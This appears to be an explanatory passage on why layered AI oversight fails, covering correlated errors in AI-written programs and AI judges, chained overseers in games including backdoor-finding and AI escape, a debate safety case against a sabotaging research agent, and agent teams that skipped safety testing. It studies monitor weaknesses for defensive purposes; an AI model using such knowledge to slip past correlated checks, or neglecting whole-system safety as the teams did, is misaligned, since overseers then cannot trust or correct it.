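In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents. They used 69 combinations of 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 screening tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

| Per million inputs | 27 student programs | 48 AI-written programs |
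|---|---|---|
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of a majority vote of three | 37 | 131 |
| Same, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

The figures for student votes and for independent votes are calculated from the published counts. Ron and colleagues see the drop from 387 to 131 as strong evidence that N-version programming with AI agents is useful. The improvement is real, but more than half of all the failures came from one very bad program, which the other two members of any trio can outvote. The remaining 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each, so a vote failed only about a quarter less often than the average program in that group.

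The AI-written programs failed less often than the students' programs, but voting helped them much less. Most of their joint failures came from one geometric mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the language or the model often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs written in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

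### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Layered oversight often relies on AI models to judge other models' work. Two very accurate judges will agree most of the time even if they have nothing in common, so researchers need a measure that allows for this. One such measure is

k = (c − e) / (1 − e)

where c is how often both judges are right or both are wrong, and e is how often that would happen by chance. Two independent judges that are each right 90% of the time have e = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they are in fact right or wrong together 91% of the time, k is 0.5.

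Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended this measure to include which wrong answer each model gave and how confident it was. They compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%. Using a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee an independent opinion.

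Later studies estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone raised the panel's accuracy.

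The test items came from a collection on which people often disagree, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. That may exaggerate the judges' errors, but the effective number was also about two on a test with fixed right answers. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, were worth about 3.5 independent ones. They also tested newer and stronger models on two sets of questions about which of two answers is better.

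| Panel | Effective number, first set | Majority right, first set | Majority right, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 1.9 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| All eleven | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

On the first set, the three top models were each right about 92% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right only 93.3% of the time. The models came from three different companies, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected under independence.

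The table also shows that the effective number of judges is a poor guide to choosing a panel. On the first set, the most accurate panel had the fewest effective judges. The mixed panel had the most on both sets, but it was the most accurate only on the second, where the strong models had lost most of their advantage. Adding judges who make different mistakes helps only if they are right often enough.

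### Chains of overseers

Nested oversight arranges AI systems in a chain. People start with a weak model they trust and have it oversee a somewhat stronger one. If that succeeds, they trust the stronger model to oversee the next, and so on. Every step in the chain has to work, whereas with layers one alarm may be enough.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with the four oversight games mentioned earlier. They scored models on the Elo scale from chess, in which an overseer with score G beats an opponent with score H with probability

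1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Each model had one score for general ability and further scores for how well it played each role. Engels and colleagues used these scores to estimate how often the best chain would succeed against a system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate, with the overseer as judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players look for a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
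| Finding a backdoor in a program | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate's lead means little, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time.

Whether more steps help depends on which side has the advantage when both are equally able. The next table applies the formula to an AI system 500 points above the first overseer, assuming that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability.

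| Steps in the chain | Overseer has a 200-point advantage at equal ability | Neither side has an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 16.4% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 13.5% | 1.2% |

With the advantage, a second step helps because each overseer faces an easier opponent. Beyond two steps, the extra chances to fail outweigh that benefit. Without the advantage, even a second step makes things worse.

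The estimates come from 2024 and 2025 models, which Engels and colleagues prompted to play the dishonest roles. The estimates also assume that the steps succeed or fail independently. The chance of success could be higher if the steps tend to succeed together, or lower if one failed step corrupts the next.

### A safety case for debate with four claims

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (2025), by Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving, outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for instance by producing false results. The company trains the agent through debate and keeps training it while it is in use. The argument rests on four claims.

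1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. Being good at the debate game means that the agent is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest while in use.
4. The agent's work is of a kind that can tolerate some errors.

If each of the four claims has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%. The 90% is illustrative and does not come from the sketch. To be 95% confident in the whole argument, the company would need nearly 99% confidence in each claim.

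The argument fails if any one of its four claims is false, so a shared cause of failure makes it more likely to hold, the opposite of its effect on layers. If the four claims always held or failed together, the chance that all were true would be 90%. If no two could fail together, it would be 60%.

Writing the claims down also shows where evidence is missing. The theorems about debate mostly support the second claim, and only under their own assumptions. Lechner and colleagues questioned the first claim, since training may never find a good strategy even if one exists. The theorems don't cover whether an agent stays honest in use or how many errors its work can tolerate.

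### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Adding agents can also change how carefully each one works. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared one AI agent with a team of nine built on the same model. In the team, a manager divided the work into eight parts, one for each programmer.

One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It could not meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between them. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

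| Model | Change in share of sepsis cases caught, team compared with one agent |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 points |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 points |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 points |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 point |

Mythos Preview, the most capable model, had the largest gap. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, it had the smallest, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. The gap on one task therefore predicted the gap on the other poorly.

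Teams tested the finished sepsis program less often than single agents did, found its failures less often, and were less likely to fix the ones they found. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, and estimate that these three behaviours account for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task. That figure may be too high, because the AI model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

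Adding reviewers did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, programmers who reviewed each other, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped two of the models somewhat.

It worked better to name one of the eight programmers as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished system and allowed to change any file. Across all five models, a lead raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 points over the ordinary team, and a safety document written by the manager raised it by 15. Using both raised it by 32 points, compared with 24 for a single agent. The combination was also the most reliable choice on the news task. In a third test, on writing consulting proposals, a similar arrangement with an ethics lead gave the best results for Opus 4.1.

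All the models were versions of Claude, and the agents were building programs rather than supervising another AI. Because the goals conflicted, catching more cases meant spending more money, so the study does not show that teams did worse work overall. But it shows that even when every part has a reviewer, the whole may go unchecked. Similarly, analysts who proved two protocols secure separately could miss a flaw in their combination.

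### When another layer is worth adding

Defenders of layering can accept all these measurements and still argue that imperfect layers reduce risk. Voting made Knight and Leveson's programs far more reliable, even though the programs clearly did not fail independently. Developers can also use a modest number of cases with known answers to measure how often checks fail on the same cases, and then look for a check that fails on different cases.

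Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, offer a method that does not need independent overseers. Several weak overseers score each action an AI agent proposes, as well as a cautious default such as doing nothing. The more an action's scores differ from those of the default, the larger its penalty. The system then chooses the action with the highest value of

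usefulness − λ × penalty

and adjusts λ after each action. If the target is at most 5% violations, λ rises by 0.95 units after a violation and falls by 0.05 after a safe action, so it takes 19 safe actions to cancel one violation. If a high enough λ prevents violations, their long-run rate can't stay above the target. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, the actual rates closely matched the targets, and weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that the researchers had made deliberately harmful.

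However, the method can respond only to violations that somebody discovers. If every overseer misses a harmful action and nobody notices it later, the action counts as safe and lowers λ. The guarantee also applies only to an average rate, so it is of little use if a single violation could be catastrophic.

If any check can stop an action, each added layer also increases false alarms. In the table below, each check misses 10% of harmful actions and wrongly stops 5% of harmless ones. As before, a tenth of the misses are shared. The false alarms are independent.

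| Checks | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 18.5% |

The second check is clearly useful. The fourth catches fewer than one more harmful action in a thousand and stops about 42 more harmless ones in a thousand. If people have to review every alarm, the extra alarms will leave them less time for each. Zhang and colleagues also point out that spreading a fixed amount of effort over more checks can make each check less reliable.

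These costs make a layer less worthwhile, but a layer makes oversight worse than before only if it weakens the existing checks. It can do this by replacing a better check, as web-inspection products did, by outvoting a better judge, as in Kohli's panels, or by leading the other layers to check less, as in the AI teams. Lean's second proof checker avoided all three problems. It ran after the kernel without replacing it, and either program could reject a proof.
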